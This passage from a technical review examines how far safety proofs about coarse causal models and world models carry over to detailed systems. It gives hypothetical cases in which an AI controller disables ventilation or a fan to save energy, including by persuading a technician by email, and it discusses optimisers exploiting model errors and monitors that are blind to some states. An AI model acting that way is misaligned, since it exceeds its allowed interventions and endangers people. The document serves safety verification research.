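The nearest published counterpart comes from bandit problems, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses an action and receives a random reward. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected reward of a detailed action differs from that of the corresponding coarse action by at most e + s. The term e is the abstraction error for the reward, measured with a Wasserstein distance, and s is the "reward discrepancy", the distance between the detailed reward and its coarsened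 version. Even when the abstraction is exact, so that e = 0, s can be large.

For this reason, even an exact abstraction may not preserve the best action. Zennaro and colleagues prove this with abstract examples, and injuries provide a more concrete one. Suppose that a minor injury has a cost of 1 and a death has a cost of 10, but the coarse model records them as grades 1 and 2:

| Action | Result | Expected cost | Expected grade |
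|---|---|---|---|
| A | Death in 20% of cases, otherwise no injury | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | Always a minor injury | 1 | 1 |

The coarse model can predict the distribution of grades perfectly and still make A look like the safer choice.

Comparing two actions in the coarse model doubles the allowance, because the model may overestimate one and underestimate the other. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, use this to reduce the simulation time needed to choose which region of a simulated country to lock down in an epidemic. They first try large groups of regions in a fast, coarse model, discard the groups that do worse than the best one by more than a threshold, and run the slower, detailed simulator only on the rest. With a threshold of 2(e + s), the best region is kept, provided the coarse model's averages are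 known accurately. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that e and s may be unknown in practice.

### Adding the error to the risk

Now suppose that the transformation is only approximate, with a total variation distance of at most ε under every allowed intervention. If harm can be read off the coarse state, then

P(i)(B) ≤ Q(ω(i))(H) + ε.

This follows at once from the definition of total variation distance, because harm is an event.

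If the proved risk in the coarse model is one in a million and ε = 0.01, the bound on the detailed risk is 1.0001%, about 10,000 times the proved risk. Even proving a coarse risk of exactly zero would only lower the bound to 1%. To bound the detailed risk at two in a million with the original proof, ε has to be one in a million. By the 3/p rule for random tests, supporting that value of ε for a single intervention takes about three million comparisons without a discrepancy, even if both models can run on the same noise.

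The bound covers the worst case, in which the whole error is missed harm. A modeller can get a tighter bound by measuring the error on the harmful event alone. The modeller can also bound the ratio between an event's probabilities in the two models. If no event is more than c times as likely in the detailed model as in the coarse one, the detailed risk is at most c times the coarse risk. With c = 2, a coarse risk of one in a million means a detailed risk of at most two in a million. But finding c requires accurate knowledge of the rarest events, which have the least data.

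Some papers report a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead of a total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). The first simplification of the room with two air conditioners has a divergence of 0.22, so the distance is at most about 0.33. If temperatures above 1 were harmful, the simplified model would give a risk of 17%, so the risk in the detailed model would be guaranteed to be at most 50%, and its true value is 39%.

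For rare harms, it's better to apply the divergence to harm directly. Merging all states into "harm" and "no harm" can't increase it, so if q is the coarse risk and r is the detailed risk,

r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.22.

If q is one in a million, this limits r to about 2.4%, compared with 33% under Pinsker's inequality. But 2.4% is still 24,000 times the proved risk.

### Keeping a margin

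When errors are measured as distances between states, the proof needs a margin instead. Suppose a room is dangerous above 30 degrees and the coarse model is never off by more than 1 degree. A proof that the coarse temperature never exceeds 29 degrees then rules out danger in the detailed model. More generally, if the gap between the two routes is at most α for every noise value and every allowed intervention, the proof must keep the coarse state more than α away from the harmful set. Otherwise, the coarse state could be within α of a harmful detailed result.

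This requires the worst-case version of the error that Beckers and colleagues define. Their threshold version gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that the gap reaches β with a probability of at most δ. Whenever harm occurs in the detailed model, either the gap is at least β or the coarse state is less than β from the harmful set. Therefore

detailed risk ≤ δ + probability that the coarse state comes within β of harm.

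If only the average gap m is known, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a gap of at least β to m/β, which can take the place of δ. For the room, this gives:

| What is known about the gap | Highest coarse temperature the proof allows | Largest possible risk of exceeding 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than 1 degree | 29 | 0 |
| 10 degrees or more in at most 1% of cases | 20 | 1% |
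| 0.5 degrees on average | 20 | 5% |
| 0.5 degrees on average | 25 | 10% |

A larger margin lowers the risk but restricts what the AI system may do. If the 1% of bad cases involve errors of 50 degrees, a margin that covers them would require the coarse temperature to stay below −20. Some variables can't have a margin at all, such as an alarm that is either on or off, where any error gives the opposite value.

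### Errors that accumulate over time

So far, ε has covered the whole run, from the intervention to the final result, but modellers often know only the error per step. For example, a machine might never fail in the coarse model, while in the detailed model it fails with a probability of 0.0001 at each step and then stays broken. Adding up this difference of 0.0001 per step over 10,000 steps gives a bound of 1. Every probability satisfies that bound, so the proof doesn't limit how likely the machine is to fail in the detailed model.

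A sharper bound exists for Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, report that two systems that match to within ε at each step differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ in the probability of anything that depends only on the first k steps. The matching states must carry the same labels, so harm has to be visible here too. For ε = 0.0001, the two bounds are:

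| Steps | Simple sum | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | No better than 100% | 99.995% |

The machine reaches the sharper bound exactly, so no tighter bound holds in general. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For the machine, this lower bound is 37%.

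Results about rewards follow the same pattern. The "simulation lemma", a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how far a policy's total reward in a model can differ from its total reward in the true environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual version overstates the error because it adds up more misplaced probability than there is. Their version instead tracks how much the model's distribution over states still overlaps with the true one. If each reward counts 0.01% less than the one before and the transition probabilities are off by 0.0001 per step, the usual bound allows an error of 99.99% of the maximum total reward, while theirs allows 50%. They prove that their bound is the best possible. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further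 progress must come from changing how models are trained rather than from better analysis of the gap.

Without a time limit, a small error per step guarantees nothing. Spork and colleagues show that, for any ε above zero, three states can match to within ε but eventually reach a goal with probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Likewise, the machine never fails in the coarse model but is certain to fail eventually in the detailed one.

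Results from the coarse model carry over to the detailed system more accurately when the horizon is short. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) compares a real padlock with an ideal, unbreakable one. It concludes that the real padlock can be treated as unbreakable for 1,000 steps, with an error of at most 1,001/99,001, or about 1.01%. The figures fit a padlock with 100,000 combinations and a thief who never repeats a guess. That thief's chance of success would be exactly 1%, only slightly below the bound.

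The total error also stays limited for tasks that end by themselves. Spork and colleagues cite a theorem that the difference in the probability of ever reaching harm is at most ε times the expected number of steps until harm either occurs or becomes impossible. If a task takes 50 steps on average, an error of 0.0001 per step adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the probability of harm, even if some runs take much longer.

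These bounds can be far too pessimistic for a particular system. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) explains that its bound approaches 1 over time because it assumes the largest possible error throughout, and describes cases in which the actual error shrinks to zero. The bounds can also be too optimistic if ε is taken only from the first step. On the epidemic grid, scattered infections form clusters as they spread, so a model that only counts people may predict the first step well but be badly wrong by the fiftieth. The per-step error therefore has to be small in every detailed state the system can reach.

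### Actions that an optimiser selects

An average over actions can hide a serious error. Suppose an AI system can choose among 1,000 actions, and the coarse model's error, averaged equally over them, is 0.001. The errors then add up to 1, so the model could be exact for 999 actions and completely wrong about the other one, predicting that it is safe when it always causes harm. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 for every action, the average has to be at most one in a million.

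An optimiser may well find the one bad action. Errors that make an action look worse than it is won't lead the optimiser to choose it. But precautions usually use resources, so if a model omits the danger of skipping one, skipping it looks like a pure saving. For example, the controller turned off the heater's fan to save electricity.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for reward models, which are trained on data to predict how good an outcome is. If a reward model's average error is low enough, the resulting policy is guaranteed to be close to the best one. But a model whose error on its data is low, though not that low, can still lead to a much worse policy, mainly because optimisation moves the system away from the situations in the data.

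*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence from simulated robots. The paper studies planners that use a learned model to predict the result of each candidate plan, score each prediction by how much it looks like a picture of the goal, and pick the plan with the best score. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the score separated success from failure well when applied to actual outcomes (0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but hardly better than chance when applied to the model's predictions (0.54). In one case, the model predicted that the arm would open a door, but the door stayed half open. Averaging similar demonstrations without the model solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

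But optimisation doesn't always exploit errors. When the robot had to push a block into position, the same kind of planner usually failed for the opposite reason. In 29 of 34 failures with one model, a known solution scored better than the chosen plan, but the planner had never tried it, so more trust in the model would have been justified. Jia and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the N candidates are about equally good, the chosen one looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N). This grows slowly, from 3.7σ for a thousand candidates to 5.3σ for a million. The error for the single disastrous action among 1,000 is much larger than this formula predicts, at about 32 times the standard deviation of all the errors.

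Evaluating the chosen policy with the same model won't reveal the problem, and using a second model may not either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviews 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven policies, all but two of which estimated those gains with a predictive model. The paper then simulates assigning refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could raise expected employment above that of a random one. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. The paper also proves that such false gains can occur even when the model is accurate on average and a separately trained model evaluates the policy. Two models with the same simplifications can share a bias, and a policy chosen because of that bias will look better than it is in both.

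A similar problem arises when a verifier uses the world model that the AI system was optimised against. The proof may be correct, but the policy it covers is no longer a random sample from the policies on which testers measured the model's error. Testers can get an unbiased estimate of the error for that policy by fixing the policy first, then running it many times in the detailed model and using none of those runs to choose it. Rare failures may still go undetected.

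### What a transferred proof has to state

Engineers often leave such assumptions vague. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only for certain starting conditions. The papers often underspecified assumptions about sensors and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

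For a proof in a coarse causal model, the definition of harm and the error bound aren't enough. The proof should also come with:

- The allowed interventions, including everything that the AI system can do. The error bound says nothing about any others.
- The low-level implementations of each intervention. If the error is an average over them, their probabilities matter too, as does any change in who chooses among them.
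- The variables that the coarse model leaves out, and the reason to believe that no allowed intervention acts on them.
- The noise distribution. If the true one differs from it by a total variation distance of η, the bound on the risk rises by η, because running the same equations on both can't increase the distance.
- The horizon, and whether the error bound applies to each step or to the whole run.

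The sum of these items bounds the detailed system's risk. If the proved risk is one in a million, the error is one in a million per step over 1,000 steps, and the noise distribution may be off by 0.001, then the detailed system's risk is at most about 0.2%. The proved risk contributes almost nothing to that bound.

### An output that acts on a dropped variable

An AI system can easily violate the third condition. Suppose a gas heater poisons the people in a building if it runs while the ventilation is off. The ventilation works 99.9% of the time, and the only allowed interventions turn the heater on or off. The marginalisation theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues lets a modeller leave out the ventilation and treat its failures as noise. The smaller model is exact, and a verifier proves that running the heater carries a 0.1% risk of poisoning.

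Now suppose that the AI system that controls the heater can also send commands to the rest of the building, and turns off the ventilation to save electricity:

| Intervention | Risk in the detailed model | Risk in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the heater on | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Turn the heater on and the ventilation off | 100% | 0.1% |

The coarse model has no variable for the ventilation, so it can only treat the second action as turning on the heater. The proof is correct, but the theorem used to apply it to the detailed model assumes that no allowed intervention acts on a dropped variable. Once an output of the system does so, the theorem no longer applies, and the error rises from 0 to 0.999. An email that persuades a technician to turn off the ventilation has the same effect as a command sent to the machine.

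The modeller could put the ventilation back into the coarse model. They could also leave it out correctly by adding the system's messages as a variable and giving the ventilation an equation that depends on them. The ventilation is then an intermediate step between a message and the poisoning, and nobody sets it directly, so the theorem applies again. But the modeller would need to know how the ventilation responds to every message the system could send, including messages that try to persuade people. It may be easier to disconnect the ventilation from anything the system can influence.

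## Coarse models that err only on the safe side

The error ε in those bounds has to be tiny because the coarse model might be understating harm by that full amount. If a coarse model can only overstate danger, its errors can't undermine a safety proof, however large they are. Formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware and software, has long relied on such one-sided models. They must allow every behaviour the detailed system can show, and may allow others.

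### Simulation relations

A transition system consists of a set of states, some of which are possible starting states, and a list of possible next states for each state. Suppose that some states are unsafe. A simulation relation pairs detailed states with coarse ones so that:

1. Every detailed starting state has a partner among the coarse starting states.
2. If x and y are partners and x can move to x′, then y can move to some partner of x′.
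3. If a detailed state is unsafe, so are all its partners.

If the coarse system can never reach an unsafe state, neither can the detailed one. To prove this, take any run x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the detailed system. The first condition gives x₀ a partner y₀ in which the coarse system can start. The second lets y₀ move to a partner y₁ of x₁, y₁ move to a partner y₂ of x₂, and so on. If some xₙ were unsafe, yₙ would be unsafe by the third condition, so the coarse system would have reached an unsafe state. The result is exact and holds for runs of any length.

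Any state map τ gives such a relation. We let one coarse state lead to another whenever some detailed state in the first can move to some detailed state in the second, and call a coarse state unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe detailed state. Pairing each detailed state x with τ(x) then satisfies all three conditions. The result is an over-approximation, which *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes as introducing new paths while preserving the original ones.

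### A tank with a false alarm

A tank holds 100 litres and starts empty. Every hour a controller reads the level. Below 50 litres, a pump adds 60 litres, and otherwise a valve drains 60 litres, or whatever is there. The level therefore alternates between 0 and 60, and the tank never overflows. Now suppose that a coarse model records only whether the level is low or high:

| Band | Level now | Level an hour later | Next band |
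|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to just under 50 | 60 to just under 110 | High or overflow |
| High | 50 to 100 | 0 to 40 | Low |

The detailed system has one possible next state at every step, but the coarse model is nondeterministic because "low" can lead to two different bands. A verifier checking the coarse model finds the run "low, overflow" and raises an alarm.

The alarm is false. The pump causes an overflow only if the level is between 40 and 50 litres, and the tank never gets there, because it starts empty and the valve never leaves more than 40 litres. Splitting the low band at 40 litres removes the alarm:

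| Band | Level now | Level an hour later | Next band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 40 | 60 to 100 | High |
| Middle | Between 40 and 50 | Between 100 and 110 | Overflow |
| High | 50 to 100 | 0 to 40 | Low |

The middle band still leads to an overflow, but no band leads to the middle one. The coarse system alternates between low and high forever, which proves that the tank is safe.

Verification tools automate this procedure, which is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. They check the coarse model and stop if it is safe. If it isn't, they try to replay the unsafe run in the detailed model. If the run replays, the fault is real. Otherwise, they use the failed replay to choose which coarse state to split, then check again. For systems with infinitely many states, the loop may never end. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State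 Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses a similar loop that refines the grid of coarse states when it is too coarse for a valid relation.

Refinement can't produce a false proof, even though it searches for a state map that gives the desired answer, much like the searches that matched algorithms to untrained neural networks. The coarse transitions for every candidate map are computed from the detailed system, so a bad choice of bands leads to false alarms but never to a missed overflow. This guarantee requires the detailed system's transitions, or at least a reliable bound on them.

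### Sets of probabilities

Suppose the pump has a 10% chance each time of running too long and adding 80 litres instead of 60. From the low band, the probability of an overflow at the next step is then 0 if the level is at most 20 litres and 10% if it is higher. No single probability is right for the whole band, so the coarse model uses the interval from 0 to 10%. A model with such intervals is called an interval Markov decision process. To get a safe bound, the verifier assumes the worst value in the interval at every step.

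Over three fillings, this gives a risk of at most 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. For a tank that starts empty, the true risk is 0.1%, because only three long pump runs in a row cause an overflow. The bound is valid but 271 times the true risk. It would be exact for a tank that started with 40 litres, which the coarse model represents the same way as an empty one.

Refinement also works for probabilistic models, although a single run usually can't show that a risk is too high. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) therefore requires the detailed system to reproduce a whole counterexample in the same way the coarse one did.

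### Distances that stay bounded

Exact matching is often too strict when states are measured in litres or degrees. Girard and Pappas introduced a looser relation in 2007, and *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) explains the need for it, since the classical relation requires two systems to produce exactly the same outputs. In an ε-approximate simulation, the outputs of related states may differ by up to ε, and the coarse system must be able to match every move of the detailed system with a move that leads to related states again. Every detailed run then has a coarse run whose outputs stay within ε of it at every step. If the detailed system can also match every move of the coarse system in this way, the relation is an approximate bisimulation.

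For example, suppose a room keeps half of its warmth each hour and a heater adds a known amount. A coarse model does the same calculation but rounds the result to the nearest degree. If the two temperatures are at most 1 degree apart now, then an hour later they are at most ½ × 1 + ½ = 1 degree apart. The gap therefore never exceeds 1 degree, so ε = 1 works for any length of time. If the room lost no warmth, rounding could add another half degree to the gap each hour, and no fixed ε would work.

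A safety proof that uses such a relation needs a margin of ε, like the 1-degree margin in the previous section. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes adding this margin as a standard step in verification by abstraction. In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026), Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues use a margin that varies with the state. They take a safety condition designed for a simple model, shrink its safe region by a function of the current mismatch, and enforce the result on the complex system. In their demonstration, a quadrotor avoids collisions using a condition designed for a point whose acceleration can be set directly.

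Bisimulation metrics measure how different two states are in a system with actions and rewards. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of grouping views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, ignoring the wallpaper. A common metric relaxes this to

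d(s, t) = maximum over actions a of (|r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ·W(s, t, a)).

Here r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states, computed with d itself. The best total rewards obtainable from s and t differ by at most d(s, t). If one machine earns 1 per step forever and another earns 0.99, then with γ = 0.9 the distance solves d = 0.01 + 0.9d, so d = 0.1, which equals the difference between their discounted totals, 10 and 9.9. These bounds are two-sided, so a safety proof that uses them still needs a margin.

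### A one-sided version of causal abstraction

The definitions of causal abstraction that Zennaro reviews in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) are two-sided, but loosening them is easy. Let the coarse model return a set of distributions for each intervention k, written set(k), and require that

τ(P(i)) is in set(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

If every harmful detailed state maps into the forbidden set H, the detailed risk under i is at most the largest probability that any member of set(ω(i)) assigns to H. An exact transformation is the special case in which each set has one member. The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose also return sets of distributions, so they allow this kind of conservative bound.

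The caretaker who counts bulbs can now handle the removal of a single bulb. The coarse model only has to allow every distribution in which N is 0 or 1 and the light follows its usual rule. The probability of light is then between 1/2 and 1, which includes the true value of 3/4. Setting total cholesterol to medium likewise gives a risk of heart disease between 10% and 80%. Unlike the average of 61%, this interval stays correct when somebody else chooses the diets, as long as they can't foresee how each patient would respond. Someone who could foresee this and always picked the worse diet might raise the risk to as much as 90%, and the set of distributions would have to allow for that.

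An intervention in an SCM replaces a variable's equation, usually for the whole run, whereas in a transition system it is an action that leads from one state to another, after which the ordinary rules apply again. To hold a variable fixed in a transition system, the modeller has to include that condition in the state, for example as "pump jammed on".

The list of actions matters as much as the list of allowed interventions. If somebody can pour 45 litres into the empty tank, the tank can reach the middle band and can actually overflow. The proof of safety no longer applies, because the coarse model has no transition for pouring. But the modeller only has to add the transitions for pouring. The existing ones remain correct, because the simulation conditions cover every state in a band, including those the tank had never reached. Exact transformations give no such guarantee, because they compare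 the two models only under the allowed interventions.

The direction of matching also depends on the purpose. According to *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022), ordinary simulation relations suit verification, while controller design requires alternating ones. In an alternating relation, every coarse action must have a matching detailed action, and the coarse model must allow every possible result of that detailed action. Surjectivity of ω plays a similar role in causal abstraction by guaranteeing that people can carry out every coarse intervention.

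A few papers connect the two traditions. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* uses causal discovery methods to learn groups of bisimilar states. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) defines a bisimulation for models that can themselves change, and extends its logic to cover what caused a particular event.

Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, use abstraction refinement to answer the same kind of question about failures. They coarsen a Markov chain and accept a candidate cause only if the lowest possible probability of failure with it exceeds the highest possible probability without it. In their example, a car fails to climb a hill. For one group of states, the probability of failure was at least 10% with the candidate and at most 15% without it, so the test was inconclusive. After they split the group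 into three, one of its states had bounds of 34.5% and 15%, which identified it as a cause. Refinement improved efficiency by up to 95%. But the method compares different runs of an unchanged system, so it doesn't cover interventions that replace an equation.

### What the one-sided relation gives up

Wide sets can make a true bound useless, as the 27.1% for the tank shows. At the extreme, a coarse model with one state that can lead anywhere simulates every system, so it cannot be used to prove anything specific about one. The same model had an abstraction error of zero. Both frameworks therefore need a reason to prefer detailed models, and in verification that reason is the false alarms that a vague model produces.

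Proving that something good will happen is harder. A coarse run that reaches a goal doesn't show that the detailed system can reach it, just as the coarse tank could overflow although the real one couldn't. A proof that every coarse run reaches the goal does apply to the detailed system, provided that system never gets stuck. But coarse runs that the detailed system can't follow often prevent such a proof. Suppose the valve drains only 10 litres an hour. A tank with 100 litres falls below 50 within six hours, but in the coarse model "high" can now lead to "high" again, so the level could stay high forever. Bands 10 litres wide would remove this loop.

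*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) reports such loops in a system with three variables. An abstraction built from data on all three couldn't be used to prove that the system would reach its goal, because slowly changing variables appeared able to stay where they were. A learned abstraction with only two variables made the proof possible from practically every state, because it mixed slow variables with fast ones. Using fewer variables can therefore make a proof easier as well as less precise.

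### Learned models with certified errors

A learned world model uses an encoder, which is a learned state map, to compress what a system observes into a short list of numbers called the latent state. Reed and colleagues show how to build a sound abstraction on top of such a map. Because several detailed states can share a latent state and then move apart, the researchers predict a set of next latent states and enlarge it by a bound on the prediction error. The verifier sorts the coarse states into "yes", "no" and "unknown".

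Their largest test is a simulated robot that a neural network steers around obstacles using 24 distance readings. They compressed its 26 variables to two and certified about 48% of the latent space with at least 99.99% confidence. Near an obstacle, safe and unsafe runs started from the same latent region, so neither "safe" nor "unsafe" would have been correct for the whole region. The guarantee assumes a noise-free system, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can vary, and enough data to learn an accurate representation.

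Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, allow for noise by learning probability intervals. For each coarse state and action, their method works as follows:

1. Collect the recorded transitions that start there.
2. Enlarge each recorded result into a box that contains every result the same noise could have produced from anywhere in the coarse state. This requires a known limit on how strongly the next state depends on the current one.
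3. For each variable, count the boxes that lie entirely within a band, which gives a lower estimate of the band's probability, and those that touch it, which gives an upper one.
4. Widen the estimates so that all the intervals are correct at once with a chosen confidence.

Treating the variables separately requires their noise to be independent, but it saves data and memory. On simulated systems such as a pendulum and a planar robot, it guaranteed a probability of success up to 25 percentage points higher than an earlier method that estimates joint probabilities did, and the model used up to 23 times less memory.

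The guarantee covers all policies in the coarse model at once, so an optimiser can choose its policy using the same data without invalidating the bound. This isn't true of an average error. But bounding the risk of rare events still takes a lot of data. If none of 1,000 boxes touches the unsafe band and each interval may fail with a probability of one in 100 million, the upper bound on the risk is about 1.8% per step. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 18 million samples for that state and action alone.

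Other guarantees cover less. *Deep SPI* (2025) uses measured errors in a world model's transitions and rewards to guarantee that small policy updates won't reduce performance. Its algorithm matched or beat a standard method on Atari games. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) bounds the error of a world model recovered from an agent's policy, but only for transitions that pass a certification test. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that engineers' older simplified models, such as those for cooling data centres, came with error bounds that most learned world models lack. However, those bounds covered only seconds ahead, and their constants didn't carry over from one installation to another.

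### Accurate models that hide danger

A small prediction error in the latent space doesn't make a model err on the safe side. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) consider a cart that balances a pole on a track. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change allows perfect predictions of the latent state, because without friction the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or velocity. In two simulated runs with identical latent histories, the cart ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 seconds in one run and 1.8 seconds in the other. A monitor that receives only the latent state and the controls can't distinguish such runs.

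A latent safety score is reliable if it never exceeds the true one. Mootz and colleagues prove that if it can, two margins must be subtracted from it, one for the prediction error and one for how much safety can vary among states with the same latent state. They then trained 30 pairs of encoders that differed only in whether training rewarded them for keeping the cart's position. Keeping it reduced the median estimate of the second margin from 0.80 to 0.03, though the prediction error was slightly larger on average. With both margins subtracted, the score still indicated safety in some region for 29 of the 30 encoders that kept the position, but for none of the 29 usable encoders that didn't. The margins are estimated from samples, so they help to compare encoders but don't certify them.

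Some facts are missing from the observations themselves. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives two examples. Ordinary camera images don't show how hot a pan is, and nobody can predict whether a bottle will spill without knowing whether it is full. A cautious model then has to assume that the pan may be too hot and that the bottle may be full.

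This caution has a price, which Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure in a simulated maze. A ball must reach a goal without touching the walls or a block, and a filter stops actions that look dangerous. They divide latent states and actions into cells. A filter with one decision per cell can accept no recorded unsafe action only if it refuses every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions there. The share of safe actions in such cells is therefore the smallest share that it has to refuse. They compared three ways of using safety labels:

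| Use of the safety labels | Safe actions in cells with an unsafe one | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train a classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| To train the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| To train a separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

The last two columns come from finer filters that can distinguish actions within a cell, all set to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% using the separate encoder. A better state map recovered most of the goals lost to caution, at least in this one maze. The 2% is a statistical guarantee for random actions like those in the data. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's own choices for future work.

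In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) sees the same weakness in current estimates of abstraction error, which are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same while the policy changes. In one example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, although forklifts use it. A one-sided model would have to allow for a collision on the shortcut until somebody collected data there. The intervals of Nazeri and colleagues do this automatically, because with no recorded transitions every interval runs from 0 to 1.

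## When the detailed model is the world itself

Researchers can run a simulated epidemic a thousand times and compare each run with a coarse model, but they can't do that with a real city because the detailed model that the definitions require doesn't exist. The condition for an exact transformation is τ(P(i)) = Q(ω(i)), and nobody can write down P(i) for the real world.

The condition involves only the coarsened distribution τ(P(i)), and a measuring instrument can supply samples from it. For example, a thermometer in a heated room gives one such sample, and nobody has to describe the molecules. If people can carry out an intervention often enough, they can compare a coarse model directly with the world. This is difficult when an intervention is too dangerous to try, or when a system, such as a national economy, exists only once.

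### Playing a model against reality

Rischel and Weichwald define an implemented model as a causal model together with a procedure for measuring each variable and a physical way of carrying out each intervention. These procedures matter as much as the equations. If T is the reading of a room thermometer at noon, someone could carry out do(T = 30) by holding a lighter next to the thermometer or taping its needle at 30, but neither would warm the room. A model in which T affects how many people take off their jumpers could correctly predict the effect of turning up a radiator but be wrong about the effect of taping the needle.

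To measure how well an implemented model describes reality, Rischel and Weichwald propose a game for two players:

1. Player A chooses an intervention and tells player B what it is.
2. A secretly tosses a fair coin. On heads, A carries out the intervention in the real world and measures the variables. On tails, A draws their values from the model.
3. B sees the values and states a probability p that they are real.
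4. B scores 1 + log₂ p if they are real and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if they are not.

(The paper prints minus signs in the scores, which would reward B for being wrong.)

B's best average score is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the real one, with logarithms to base 2. It ranges from 0, when the model is perfect and B can do no better than answer 1/2 every time, to 1, when B can always tell the model from reality. Suppose turning on a heater really makes a room warm in 90% of cases and the model predicts 50%. B should answer 64% after seeing a warm room and 17% after seeing a cold one, for an average score of about 0.15 points a round.

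Rare disasters are much harder to detect. If the intervention causes a disaster in one in 1,000 cases and the model predicts none, B earns only about 0.0005 points a round, because a disaster reveals that the outcome came from reality in only one round out of 2,000. Random tests of a simulator have the same weakness, but here A has to cause real disasters to find the error.

The game also allows a shortcut. Suppose that people have already tested a reference model M, the most accurate one they have, and that a modeller simplifies it to M′. Writing e for B's best average score, Rischel and Weichwald expect that

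√e(M′) ≤ √e(M) + error of the simplification.

If M is within 0.1 of reality and its simplification M′ has an error of 0.05 relative to M, then M′ is within 0.15 of reality, with no need to repeat the experiments. M′ may even be closer to reality than M, since simplifying can happen to remove a mistake in M.

This is a sensible substitute for the missing detailed model, but it rests on two assumptions and isn't a theorem about the world. The first is that an intervention in M′ has the same effect as one of its implementations in M, drawn at random. The second is that measuring a variable in M′ amounts to measuring M's variables and coarsening the results. Rischel and Weichwald say that "the same" has only an informal meaning here. The first assumption fails when somebody new chooses the implementations differently. The value of e(M) covers only interventions that somebody has been willing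 to carry out.

### The assumption that links a proof to a machine

Engineers face the same gap whenever they prove something about a robot or an aircraft. Li and colleagues describe it by separating two kinds of guarantee. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model m and of the materials x that engineers used to build or check it, such as training data. An operational guarantee is a statement about a real system w in its real environment e, and observations must be able to refute it. An assumption A is a statement about all four, and it connects the two guarantees:

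if m and x satisfy the abstract guarantee, and A holds for w, e, m and x, then w and e satisfy the operational guarantee.

One such assumption is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the readings a system receives in operation follow the same distribution as the data the model is based on. Some monitors have statistical guarantees that depend on this assumption. If a camera trained on summer images has to work in snow, those guarantees no longer apply.

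The rule is valid for any sufficiently strong A, including "the model is right about everything that matters", so its usefulness depends on what people put into A. Li and colleagues therefore excluded irrefutable statements from their survey, such as the assumption that the environment behaves reasonably. Causal abstraction can make part of A precise, but it can't turn A into a theorem, because w is a machine, not a formula. Experiments can support or refute A.

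Li and colleagues also call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee, but their rule treats it as part of a sufficient condition. The difference matters when an assumption fails, because the camera may still work well in snow even though the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it to.

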